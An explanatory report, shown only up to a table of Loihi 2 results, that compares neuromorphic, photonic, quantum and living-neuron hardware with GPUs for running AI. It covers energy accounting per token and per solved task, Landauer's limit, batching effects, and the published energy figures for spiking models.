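# Quantum, neuromorphic, photonic and biological hardware for advanced AI: energy, representational capacity and alignment

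## Four kinds of hardware and the digital chips they compete with

Almost all the hardware that trains and runs AI systems today is made of digital silicon chips, which represent each number as a string of bits and do arithmetic by switching transistors on and off. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These chips are all digital, and together they make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

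Researchers and companies are also developing other substrates, the physical media that carry out computation. Four come up most often as possible hardware for advanced AI. Neuromorphic chips are modelled on the brain's organisation, photonic processors calculate with light, quantum computers use the quantum states of very small or very cold systems, and neural cultures are living neurons grown on electrodes. None of the four runs today's leading models. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) judged neuromorphic and photonic hardware promising but not ready for production at that scale, and did not cover quantum computers or living tissue.

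### What a neural network computes

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which process information in a series of steps called layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, the activations, which depend on whatever input the network is handling. It multiplies them by a table of other numbers, the weights, which the network learned earlier and which normally stay fixed while it is in use. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

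$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cdot 3 + (-1)\cdot 2 \\ 1\cdot 3 + (-3)\cdot 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The layer then puts each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, returns max(0, x), so the 4 stays as it is, the −3 becomes 0, and the next layer receives (4, 0).

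Without that last step, adding layers would not expand what a network can represent. Two weight matrices with nothing between them are equivalent to one, since V(Wx) = (VW)x, so a hundred purely linear layers can do no more than a single layer. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unconventional neural hardware, gives the example of XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, which a purely linear network cannot represent. This matters for hardware because some substrates, especially light, produce weighted sums easily but nonlinear functions only with difficulty.

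The small example took four multiplications, and each product was added to a running sum. Each of these multiply-and-add steps is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the MAC is the most frequent operation in modern neural networks, and it counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the example took eight operations.

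Training sets the weights. The network makes predictions on a large body of data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference applies the trained network to new inputs. A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". The model normally generates one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the layers, so a model that reasons at length before answering makes many passes.

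Precision is the number of bits to which a value can be reliably distinguished. In digital hardware, designers choose it. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. At 4 bits, the same model fits in 35 gigabytes, but each weight can take only 16 different values. Patel and Singh report that some methods compress weights to 3 or 4 bits with very little loss of accuracy. An analog device represents a number by a continuous quantity, such as a current or a brightness, so noise sets its effective precision. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, argue that analog hardware has an opportunity because large models tolerate low precision.

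### How a GPU does it, and why the weights travel

The standard AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which performs many calculations at the same time. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes how a GPU multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. The GPU divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of parallel threads. Each group steps through the matching rows and columns, loading weights and activations, multiplying them and adding up the products. Specialised circuits called tensor cores speed this up by multiplying small blocks of numbers, such as 4 by 4 blocks, instead of single pairs.

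In an ordinary chip, memory sits millimetres to centimetres away from the processor cores, as Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala explain in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nvidia's A100 has 40 megabytes of shared cache on the chip itself, far too little to hold the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. The weights are therefore stored in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and the GPU fetches them again for every token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) reports that to produce one token with a model of this size, a GPU loads all the weights but less than 1.4 gigabytes of activations and stored context.

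The specifications that Patel and Singh list for Nvidia's B200 allow a rough estimate of the effect on speed. The chip reads 8 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading 140 gigabytes for one token takes at least 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, 70 billion MACs or 140 billion operations, would take about 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second. With one user and one token at a time, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

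Operators avoid much of this memory traffic by serving many requests together, because the GPU can load a weight once and apply it to every request in the batch. The number of requests served together is called the batch size. Nvidia gives the example of a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, for which the GPU performs about one operation per byte it reads with a single input vector and 315 with 512 vectors. An older Nvidia chip, the V100, needs between 40 and 139 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so memory limits its speed with one vector and arithmetic limits it with 512.

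Batching has a limit, though, because each request has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from earlier tokens, which the chip must reread at every step for that request alone. *BOOST* (2026) reports that the model DeepSeek R1 has 670 gigabytes of weights and needs another 1 gigabyte of cache for each user with a context of about 32,000 tokens.

Moving data takes energy as well as time, and much of the case for new substrates is that they would move less of it. Designers of digital chips are also trying to move less data. Groq keeps all of a model's weights in fast on-chip memory, but each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so one 70-billion-parameter model needs around 576 chips. Any new substrate has to beat these designs as well as a GPU serving one user.

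### What carries the signal in each alternative

In a neuromorphic chip, information travels as spikes, which are brief pulses or short messages that a unit sends only when it has something to signal. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes how spikes are processed in a core of Loihi 2, an Intel research chip. A synapse block multiplies incoming spikes by the weights and adds up the products, then a neuron block updates its internal state and may send spikes of its own. The memory sits beside the circuits that use it. Some neuromorphic chips go further and use in-memory computing, in which the device that stores a weight also does the multiplication. A voltage across an adjustable resistor produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add together.

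A photonic processor encodes numbers in light, as brightness or as phase (the position of the wave in its cycle). *LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a simple way to multiply two numbers by sending light through two modulators in a row, each of which lets through an adjustable fraction of it. If the first passes half and the second passes two fifths, one fifth of the light comes out, which is the product. Beams of different wavelengths merged into one channel do not interfere, so their power adds up to the weighted sum. Other designs use interference in a mesh of adjustable light paths. In most practical systems, electronics still handles the nonlinear function, and converters turn digital numbers into analog signals and back.

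The carrier in a quantum computer is the joint state of its qubits. *Introduction to Quantum Machine Learning and Quantum Architecture Search* (2025) treats the state of n qubits as a vector of 2^n entries, called amplitudes, and each operation, or gate, as a matrix that multiplies it. Each new amplitude is thus a weighted sum of old ones, and training adjusts the rotation angles of the gates. The matrix must be unitary, which means it preserves the length of the vector, and the 2-by-2 example above is not. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly, because measurement collapses the state, as *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026) notes. Twenty qubits have about a million amplitudes, but measuring all the qubits in one run returns only 20 bits.

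A neural culture uses the electrical pulses of living cells. A neuron receives pulses through its synapses, their effects build up across its membrane, and it fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of each synapse acts as a weight, as Fischer and colleagues put it, and the tissue changes those strengths through its own biology. Electrodes deliver inputs as small electrical stimuli and record the pulses the cells produce in response. The cells may form a flat layer or a three-dimensional cluster called an organoid.

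### Technologies that are easy to confuse

Light is already used in computing to move data. Google's TPU v4 system connects its digital AI chips through a reconfigurable optical network, and *Who Needs DRAM?* proposes streaming a model's weights to the processor over optical fibre. In both cases transistors do all the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues consider optics the definitive solution for such links, but they say it remains unclear when and how optical computing gives a sustained advantage for the whole system. The success of optical links is therefore weak evidence that photonic processors will succeed.

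Some quantum computers are also photonic. They use quantum states of light, such as single photons, as qubits, whereas a photonic processor for neural networks typically uses ordinary laser light whose brightness represents a number. The two share components and some of the same literature. For example, *Integrated photonic computing* (2026), a review, cites a modular photonic quantum computer alongside optical neural networks. But a processor that uses ordinary laser light does not gain 2^n amplitudes from n beams, and theoretical results about quantum speed-ups do not apply to it.

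The term "brain-inspired" is also too broad, since it is used for both digital chips and living neurons. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes Loihi 2 as a fully digital silicon chip. Cortical Labs grows real neurons directly on its chips and sells the result as a computer. Stan (2026) reported in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating in Singapore* that a rack of 20 of these machines was switched on in August 2026. People probably confuse the two technologies mostly because both involve spikes, synapses and a silicon chip. An energy figure for the human brain is not evidence about either one unless someone shows that the chip or the neuron culture does comparable work.

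Quantum-inspired software borrows mathematics from quantum theory but runs on ordinary chips. *Making Repeated Variational Circuit Optimization Efficient on GPUs* (2026) deals with a related case, trainable quantum circuits simulated on a GPU. An exact simulation stores every amplitude, so the memory doubles with each extra qubit. At 8 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits need about 8.6 gigabytes and 40 qubits nearly 9 terabytes. Simulations can test a quantum algorithm on a small scale, but they don't measure a quantum computer's speed or energy use. The word "quantum" is ambiguous for physical devices too. Fischer and colleagues point out that some superconducting circuits depend on quantum physics, passing single units of magnetic flux as pulses, but have no qubits.

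### Four questions for a comparison

The most familiar question is how many joules each substrate uses per unit of useful computation, such as one token from a language model. The answer depends heavily on the accounting boundary, which determines which parts of a system the figure includes. Counting the lasers and converters greatly raises the figure for an optical core, and counting life support does the same for a dish of neurons.

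Low energy use is of little value if the hardware cannot do the task, so a comparison must also cover what each substrate can represent and learn. That means the functions it can express, the number of distinct states it can hold and read out, and whether there is a workable way to train it at scale.

How to copy and maintain a trained system gets less attention. On a digital chip, the weights are a file that an operator can load onto ten thousand machines. It is much less clear how to copy a set of analog devices whose properties drift, or a culture of living neurons whose learned state is in its synapses, or how long either keeps working.

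Hardware may also affect whether people can inspect a trained system and correct it. On a GPU, a developer with access to the model can record every weight and activation, change one of them and run the same input again. Measurement disturbs a quantum state, and a neural culture has far fewer electrodes than neurons, so the methods safety researchers now use on digital models may not transfer to quantum or biological hardware.

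## Counting energy per useful computation

An energy figure for AI hardware is joules divided by a count of something, such as tokens. A joule is one watt for one second, so a chip that draws 1,000 watts while producing 5,000 tokens a second uses 0.2 joules per token. Published figures for similar chips can differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because researchers count different things and include different equipment when they measure energy.

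### Operations, inferences, tokens and solved tasks

Energy per operation is what a device uses for one multiplication or one addition. Energy per inference is the cost of one complete run, such as classifying an image or answering a request. For language models the usual figure is energy per token, which normally means all the energy of a request, including the energy for reading the prompt, divided by the number of tokens the model wrote. Energy per solved task divides all the energy spent, failures included, by the number of tasks the system got right. If an attempt takes n tokens on average and a fraction p of attempts succeed, then

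$$E_{\text{solved}} = \frac{n \times E_{\text{token}}}{p}$$

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, GPUs can perform more 8-bit than 16-bit operations per second, so 8-bit arithmetic appears to use less energy per operation. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, compared language models in both formats. With batches of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit version used more energy per token in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. Converting numbers between formats takes extra steps, and small batches left more of the faster arithmetic units idle. The 8-bit version usually used less energy only with batches of 65 to 256, with a median saving of 11%.

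Energy per token can also fall while energy per request rises. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, describe the energy of a batch whose answers are N tokens long as

$$E_{\text{batch}}(N) = E_{\text{fixed}} + N \times E_{\text{step}}$$

The fixed part of the energy goes to setup and reading the prompts, and each step after that adds one token to every answer in the batch. Longer answers spread the fixed part over more tokens. The team ran Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on an Nvidia H200 with 16 requests at a time and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When they lengthened the answers from 10 tokens to 512, energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, while the energy for the batch rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. Measured by energy per token, a model that padded its answers this much would look about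 ten times as efficient. For very long answers, energy per token rises again because the chip must reread a larger key-value cache for each new token. On the same GPU, with shorter prompts, Llama-3.2-3B used 0.34 joules per token for 128-token answers and 1.6 joules per token for 8,192-token answers.

Energy can also be counted per solved task. Vellaisamy and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 500 mathematics problems and capped how long it could reason. On an H100, raising the cap from 64 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy from 26.0% to 68.8% and energy per problem from 317 to 2,351 joules. Energy per correct answer therefore rose from about 1,220 to 3,420 joules. The short cap used less energy per correct answer but left almost three quarters of the problems unsolved, and the additional correct answers under the long cap took about 4,750 joules each. For another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,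 a cap of 256 tokens gave the most correct answers per joule.

Energy per solved task means little without the success rate, because a system can score well by solving only the easy problems. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating inference, proposes reporting joules per token at a fixed quality and level of service. It makes sense to hold both fixed when comparing substrates too.

### Landauer's limit

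In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Before erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. The bit's entropy has gone down, so heat must carry at least as much entropy into the surroundings. At absolute temperature T, with k as Boltzmann's constant, the minimum per bit is

$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2 \approx 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{J}$$

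at room temperature. The limit applies to any physical medium, though only to steps that lose information. An operation whose input can be worked out from its output has no such minimum. Cooling a device lowers the limit, but even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the gain.

Present hardware uses so much more energy than this limit that the limit barely constrains it. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, puts modern computers about a billion times above it. Most digital chips use CMOS, the standard transistor technology, which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. According to *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026), erasing a bit in these circuits takes far more energy than the minimum, largely because discharging the capacitors releases heat.

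*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the Landauer limit to whole tokens and gets a larger gap. It assigns 12 bits of information to a token, which gives a floor of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and estimates that current practice uses about 10¹⁹ times as much energy. That floor counts only the information in the finished token. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 70 billion multiply-accumulates to produce the token, and if each one overwrites a 32-bit running sum, the erasures alone have a floor of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules, nearly 200 billion times the paper's floor. A fully reversible computer could avoid those erasures in principle, but today's AI chips are not reversible.

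*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a nearer limit by adding up the main energy uses of a CMOS processor designed purely for efficiency, including losses in its wires. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than the processors of the time. Each operation would then use about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules), still about 70,000 times Landauer's limit for one bit. Wires and transistors will therefore probably limit the efficiency of digital chips long before thermodynamics does.

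### Where to draw the accounting boundary

Fischer and colleagues distinguish three boundaries for counting energy. The narrowest includes only the core substrate, where the computation happens. The second adds the equipment that drives the core and reads it out. The third covers the full system, including whichever converters, pumps, lasers, cryogenic cooling, incubation or life support the substrate needs. Their protocol for comparing substrates requires researchers to state which boundary an energy figure uses.

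The protocol also ties the energy figure to a task. One reference task is classifying images of 28 by 28 pixels, which researchers may compress to as few as 16 numbers for a substrate that cannot take 784 inputs. The other is predicting or controlling a signal over 100 to 1,000 time steps. Researchers report energy per classified image or per time step, along with accuracy over repeated runs and at several noise levels. They also report how they encoded the inputs and trained the system, and they separate the substrate's own delay from that of the surrounding electronics. These rules are sensible, but the tasks are tiny by the standards of current AI. A good result would show that a substrate can compute, but not whether its energy figure would stay low at the size of a language model.

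Fischer and colleagues also give order-of-magnitude figures for energy per operation, which they call illustrative. These are some of them:

| Substrate | Joules per operation | Speed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU or TPU (Google's AI chip) | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁹ |
| In-memory computing with adjustable resistors | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² | 10⁶ to 10⁹ |
| Photonic hardware | core far below 10⁻¹²; full system varies | 10⁹ to 10¹¹ |
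| Living cells and neurons | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² | 10 to 1,000 |
| Spintronic and superconducting circuits | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁹ to 10¹¹ |
| DNA in solution | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Microfluidic and pneumatic circuits | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | 1 to 100 |

The entries in the middle column can't be ranked directly because they count different kinds of operation. A GPU's operations are arithmetic, whereas an operation in living tissue or a DNA solution is a biological or chemical event with no fixed arithmetic equivalent. DNA's figure is excellent, but a single operation takes between 15 minutes and a day. The photonic entry covers only the optical core, and the authors note that published optical figures vary widely depending on what each team counts. A core that uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation is no better than a GPU if its converters add 10⁻¹² joules to each one, so the result depends on how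 many operations can share each conversion. The table has no rows for quantum computers or standard silicon neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 because the survey excludes them.

Energy figures for digital hardware also depend on which components are measured. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, taking separate readings for the GPUs, CPUs, memory and whole machine. The server drew an average of 1,406 watts while a language model worked on coding tasks. The two GPUs used 785 watts, the CPUs 333 and the memory 14. The remaining 274 watts went mainly to fans and power-conversion losses. Across three kinds of work, GPU readings alone missed 41% to 45% of the server's energy use.

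Data centres also spend energy on cooling and on distributing power. Operators measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power the whole facility draws divided by the power that reaches the computers. *Position* gives an industry average of about 1.56 and 1.08 to 1.09 for leading sites. Together, the server measurements and these ratios imply that each joule used by the GPU corresponds to about 1.7 to 1.8 joules at the server and between 1.8 and 2.8 joules at the building's electricity meter. The server figure comes from a single machine whose CPUs use an unusually large amount of power, so other servers will differ somewhat. Even so, comparing a photonic core alone with a data centre's total consumption overstates the core's advantage by a factor of two or three.

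### From the specification sheet to a measured token

The simplest digital baseline comes from a chip's specifications. Nvidia's B200 has a rated power of about 1,000 watts and a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{J/s}}{2.25\times10^{15}\ \text{operations/s}} \approx 0.44\times10^{-12}\ \text{J}$$

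or 0.44 picojoules per operation and 0.89 per multiply-accumulate. This is a nameplate figure. It assumes that the chip draws its full rated power and keeps every arithmetic unit busy, which rarely happens when a model is writing text.

Manufacturers often advertise a peak speed that assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip can skip half of the weights because they are zero. For the H100, the B200's predecessor, *Position* lists a BF16 peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, but Vellaisamy and colleagues point out that this figure assumes sparsity. The dense figure is half as large, about 990 trillion, so at 700 watts the H100 uses about 0.71 picojoules per dense operation. Using the advertised figure would give 0.35 picojoules and wrongly suggest that the H100 uses less energy per operation than the B200.

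Nameplate figures also don't reflect some differences that matter in use. The H200 model that Vellaisamy and colleagues tested has a nameplate figure of about 0.72 picojoules per operation, slightly worse than the H100's, but it used 16% to 39% less energy per token in matched tests on three ordinary Llama models. Its faster memory (4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35) probably explains part of the gain, although the two test machines also differed in other ways.

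Chung and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements here, testing 46 models on seven tasks in 1,858 configurations, using H100 and B200 GPUs. They ran the language models on widely used serving software and waited until the server was handling as many requests as the settings allowed. They then divided the energy used in that steady state by the number of tokens generated. All their energy figures cover only the GPUs.

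Qwen 3 32B is a convenient reference point because it has 32 billion weights and fits on a single B200. In ordinary conversation, it used 0.151 joules per token, with up to 512 requests in a batch and answers averaging 627 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, it reasoned at length, averaging 7,035 tokens per response. Longer texts take up more memory, so the batch could hold only 128 requests, and the energy rose to 0.312 joules per token. Each response used an average of 95 joules in conversation and 2,192 joules on the science questions. Across all the language models in the study, each at its most efficient setting, the averages were 184 and 4,625 joules per response.

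At the nameplate figure, this model would use about 0.03 joules per token, a fifth to a tenth of the measured values. Much of a GPU's energy goes to things other than arithmetic, so a new device's advantage over a GPU per operation is a poor guide to its advantage per token.

Later in 2026, Luo and colleagues measured higher energy use per token on two GPUs of the same generation as the B200, running a slightly smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. At the heaviest load they tested, the server used 0.92 joules per token. The GPUs used about 0.54 joules of that, more than three times what the B200 needed for Qwen 3 32B in conversation. The difference may reflect both the hardware and the load. The two GPUs have slower memory and must exchange data with each other, and the server was generating text for only about 20 requests at once, compared with as many as 512 in the B200 test.

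### The effect of batch size

Sharing each weight across a batch saves energy as well as time. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, a model of GPU energy use, list measured energies for the parts of an Nvidia A100. Reading one byte from its main memory takes about 105 picojoules, so a 16-bit weight takes 210. The multiplication and addition that use the weight take 1.4 picojoules together. With B requests in the batch, each weight costs each request roughly

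$$\frac{210}{B} + 1.4\ \text{pJ}$$

for every token. One request alone pays 211 picojoules. In a batch of 64, each pays 4.7, which is 45 times less.

Measurements on an H100 show a drop of about the same size. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-32B with different batch sizes and recorded 12.85 joules per token for a single request, 0.88 for a batch of 16 and 0.30 for a batch of 64. Across the models tested, going from 1 request to 64 cut the energy per token by a factor of up to 47, and in most cases by more than 40. The close agreement with the formula is partly luck, because the formula leaves out the GPU's constant power draw, the key-value cache, and the zeros used to pad small batches. It would predict only about 7 joules per token for a single request.

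Chung and colleagues, who studied realistic servers, found a smaller saving, three- to fivefold. This is probably because the smallest batches in their format comparison already held 8 requests, and most of the saving from sharing weights has been made by that point.

At the other extreme, Luo and colleagues ran one coding agent alone, a model that works through a programming task by running commands and reading the results. The server used 58 joules per output token, 63 times as much as under the heaviest load. The agent had no other requests to share the weights with, it reread a growing history, and the GPUs sat idle while it ran tests. One attempt at a task took about 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. The energy per solved task must be higher unless every attempt succeeded.

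Operators cannot increase batch size indefinitely, because each user waits longer for the next token as the batch grows, and the memory eventually fills up. Chung and colleagues found that a single H100 running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had room for batches of only 64. Adding a second H100 raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%, even though two chips were drawing power. Long prompts also reduce the energy savings from batching, because the GPU has to process each one separately. For Llama-3.2-1B writing 10-token answers, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that batches of 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with 512-token prompts, but only by a factor of 1.17 with prompts eight times as long.

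The right comparison for a new substrate therefore depends on how people would use it. Suppose a new chip ran Qwen3-32B at 1 joule per token. It would use a thirteenth of the energy per token of an H100 serving one user, but three times that of an H100 serving 64 users. A robot or a phone usually serves one user, so the single-user figure is a fair comparison there. In a data centre with plenty of traffic, the new chip would have to beat an H100 serving many users at once.

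### Why the baseline keeps moving

GPUs are also becoming more energy-efficient. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 on language models at equal limits on the delay between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median reduction of 35%. Results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The worst case came under a tight limit on this delay, where two H100s sharing the work could run a larger batch than one B200.

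Better software lowers energy per token on existing chips. On an H100, Vellaisamy and colleagues switched to FlashAttention-2, which reorganises part of the calculation so that less data moves through memory. Energy per token for Llama-3.2-3B fell by 13% with a single short prompt and by 52% with a batch of 16 longer ones. In Verma's tests, compressing the weights of Qwen3-32B cut energy per token from 12.85 to 8.16 joules for a single request and from 0.30 to 0.227 joules in a batch of 64, although he did not establish whether the compressed model's answers were as accurate.

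A claimed advantage over "a GPU" therefore needs a model number, a batch size and a date. Patel and Singh report that the major vendors now plan to release new AI chips roughly every year. If each generation used 35% less energy than the last, which is only a guess from one transition, a device with a tenfold advantage today would lose it after about five generations.

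## Neuromorphic chips

Engineers use the word "neuromorphic" for chips that have little in common, so an energy figure for "neuromorphic hardware" is of little use without knowing which chip it describes. Katti and colleagues describe a neuromorphic processor as a network of neural units joined by synapses. A neural unit is a circuit whose internal state changes over time and in response to signals, and a synapse is a learnable weighted connection. A strict definition also requires that the units communicate by spikes and that the weights are stored beside or inside the circuits that use them.

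| Chip | Circuits | Sends spikes | Where the weights sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | digital | yes | memory in each core |
| SpiNNaker2 (SpiNNcloud Systems) | digital | yes | memory beside each small processor |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg University) | analog and digital | yes | synapse array beside the neuron circuits |
| HERMES (IBM) | analog and digital | no | in the devices that multiply |
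| NorthPole (IBM) | digital | no | memory in each core |

Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 both meet the strict definition. A Loihi 2 chip has 120 cores that each run up to 8,192 neurons, and its spikes can be graded, meaning they carry a number. SpiNNaker2 has 152 small ARM-based processors that simulate neurons in software. NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks and shares only the memory layout with them, so its results are evidence about local memory, not spikes.

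HERMES belongs to a family of chips that compute with memristive devices, which are resistors that keep an adjustable conductance without power. Some of these devices change conductance by forming and breaking a conducting filament. Others, including those in HERMES, switch a material between a crystalline and a glassy state. The conductances store the weights, so the chip can compute a weighted sum without moving them. For example, if two devices with conductances of 2 and 1 microsiemens receive 0.3 and 0.2 volts, their shared wire carries 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 microamperes. A conductance cannot be negative, so the circuit normally represents a negative weight by subtracting one device's current from another's.

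On paper, the neuromorphic chip HERMES has only a modest advantage in energy efficiency so far. Katti and colleagues list it at 2.48 trillion operations per joule when it reads at high precision and 9.76 trillion at low precision. They list Nvidia's H100 at 5.65 trillion, but that figure uses a peak speed that assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, it is about 2.8 trillion. HERMES has room to improve because it is made with an older manufacturing process than the H100 (14 nanometres against 5). Variation between devices and the small number of weights that fit on a chip are the main obstacles.

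### A spiking neuron, step by step

The usual model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps one number, the membrane potential V, and updates it at every time step:

$$V[t] = \beta V[t-1] + I[t]$$

Here I is the weighted sum of the spikes that have just arrived, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old potential survives the leak. If V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and V returns to 0. With β = 0.5 and θ = 1, a neuron might go through these steps:

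| Step | Left from before | Input | V | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | no |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | no |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | yes, V returns to 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Without the leak, the neuron would have fired at step 3, because 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4. Both the timing and the size of inputs therefore affect whether the neuron fires.

Spikes also simplify the arithmetic. When an input is either 0 or 1, the chip adds the weight or skips it instead of multiplying. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (2, −1) and (1, −3). If only the first input fires, the chip adds each neuron's first weight to get (2, 1) and never reads the second weights. Larger numbers are harder to send. A neuron can send 3 as three spikes spread over several time steps, one spike at a particular moment, or one graded spike.

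### Why spikes should save energy

The efficiency argument has three premises:

1. Only a few neurons fire at any moment.
2. A silent neuron uses no energy.
3. Each weight stays beside the neuron that uses it, so a spike never triggers a fetch from distant memory.

If all three hold, energy use depends on how many spikes occur and hardly at all on how large the network is. Researchers usually quantify the saving with a short formula, in which T is the number of time steps and r is the firing rate, the fraction of neurons that fire in each step:

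$$\frac{E_{\text{spiking}}}{E_{\text{ordinary}}} = \frac{T \times r \times E_{\text{addition}}}{E_{\text{MAC}}}$$

The customary values are 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiply-accumulate, both for circuits made with an old 45-nanometre process.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, converted ordinary language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters into spiking ones. Their version of LLaMA2-7B uses 8 time steps and has a firing rate of 0.216, so it performs 8 × 0.216 = 1.73 additions for each multiply-accumulate in the original. Those additions use 1.56 picojoules, compared with 4.6 for the multiply-accumulate, a saving of about two thirds. The paper reports a much larger reduction, from 31.77 joules to 0.67, because its operation count is 16 times lower than this calculation gives. The team apparently scales operations by their number of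 bits. Some discount is fair, since adding small numbers takes less energy, but both savings are calculated from arithmetic operations rather than measured.

Arithmetic also uses only a small part of the energy. In *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026), a simulator of spiking networks on multi-chip systems, one spike arriving at one synapse of a Loihi 2 uses about 23 picojoules, mostly to read the weight from the core's own memory. If a read uses 22 picojoules in both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the spiking version uses 1.73 × 22.9 = 39.6 picojoules where the original uses 26.6, or about 50% more. With memory reads included, spikes save energy only if T × r is below about 1.2. A firing rate of 0.2 over eight steps gives 1.6, which is too high.

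The second premise fails on real chips because transistors leak current and clocks keep running. Oh and Lee cite measurements in which this static power made up 58% to 88% of a Loihi 2 system's total. They also recalculated the energy of three published spiking networks for image recognition. The original paper for one, the Spike-driven Transformer, estimated 4.5 millijoules per image. Counting spikes as a chip would process them raised this to 8.5 millijoules. Including weight reads raised it to 185, neuron updates and message traffic to 249, and the static power of 164 chips to 353. The recalculated totals for the other two networks were 42 and 30 times their published estimates. With every assumption set in the networks' favour, the totals for all three were still between 10 and 26 times the published estimates.

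These are simulations too, and they don't compare spiking networks with GPUs. The simulator's Loihi 2 settings come from one published measurement. With those settings, it matched a second measurement but underestimated the active power of a third workload, an audio denoiser, by a factor of 11 to 22, which suggests that real energy use may be higher still. Oh and Lee's survey is harder to dispute. Of the 17 papers it covers on spiking transformers and spiking language models from 2023 to 2026, 13 used the customary formula or a close variant, and none reported energy measured on neuromorphic hardware. Oh and Lee say their search was not exhaustive, so such a measurement could exist elsewhere.

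### A language model on Loihi 2

The most informative hardware result is from March 2025. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* describes a language model with 370 million ternary weights, each of which is −c, 0 or +c for some constant c. The model replaces attention, the part of a transformer that draws on all earlier tokens, with a recurrent unit that carries a fixed-size state forward, so it needs no growing key-value cache. The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on a separate chip.

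| Hardware and model | Energy per generated token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips, ternary model (370M) | 0.405 J | 41.5 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, Alireo (400M) | 0.72 J | 14 to 15 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, Qwen2 (500M) | 0.79 J | 13 to 14 |
| H100, same ternary model | 10.1 J | 13 |
| H100, ordinary transformer (370M) | 5.5 to 5.6 J | 22 to 23 |

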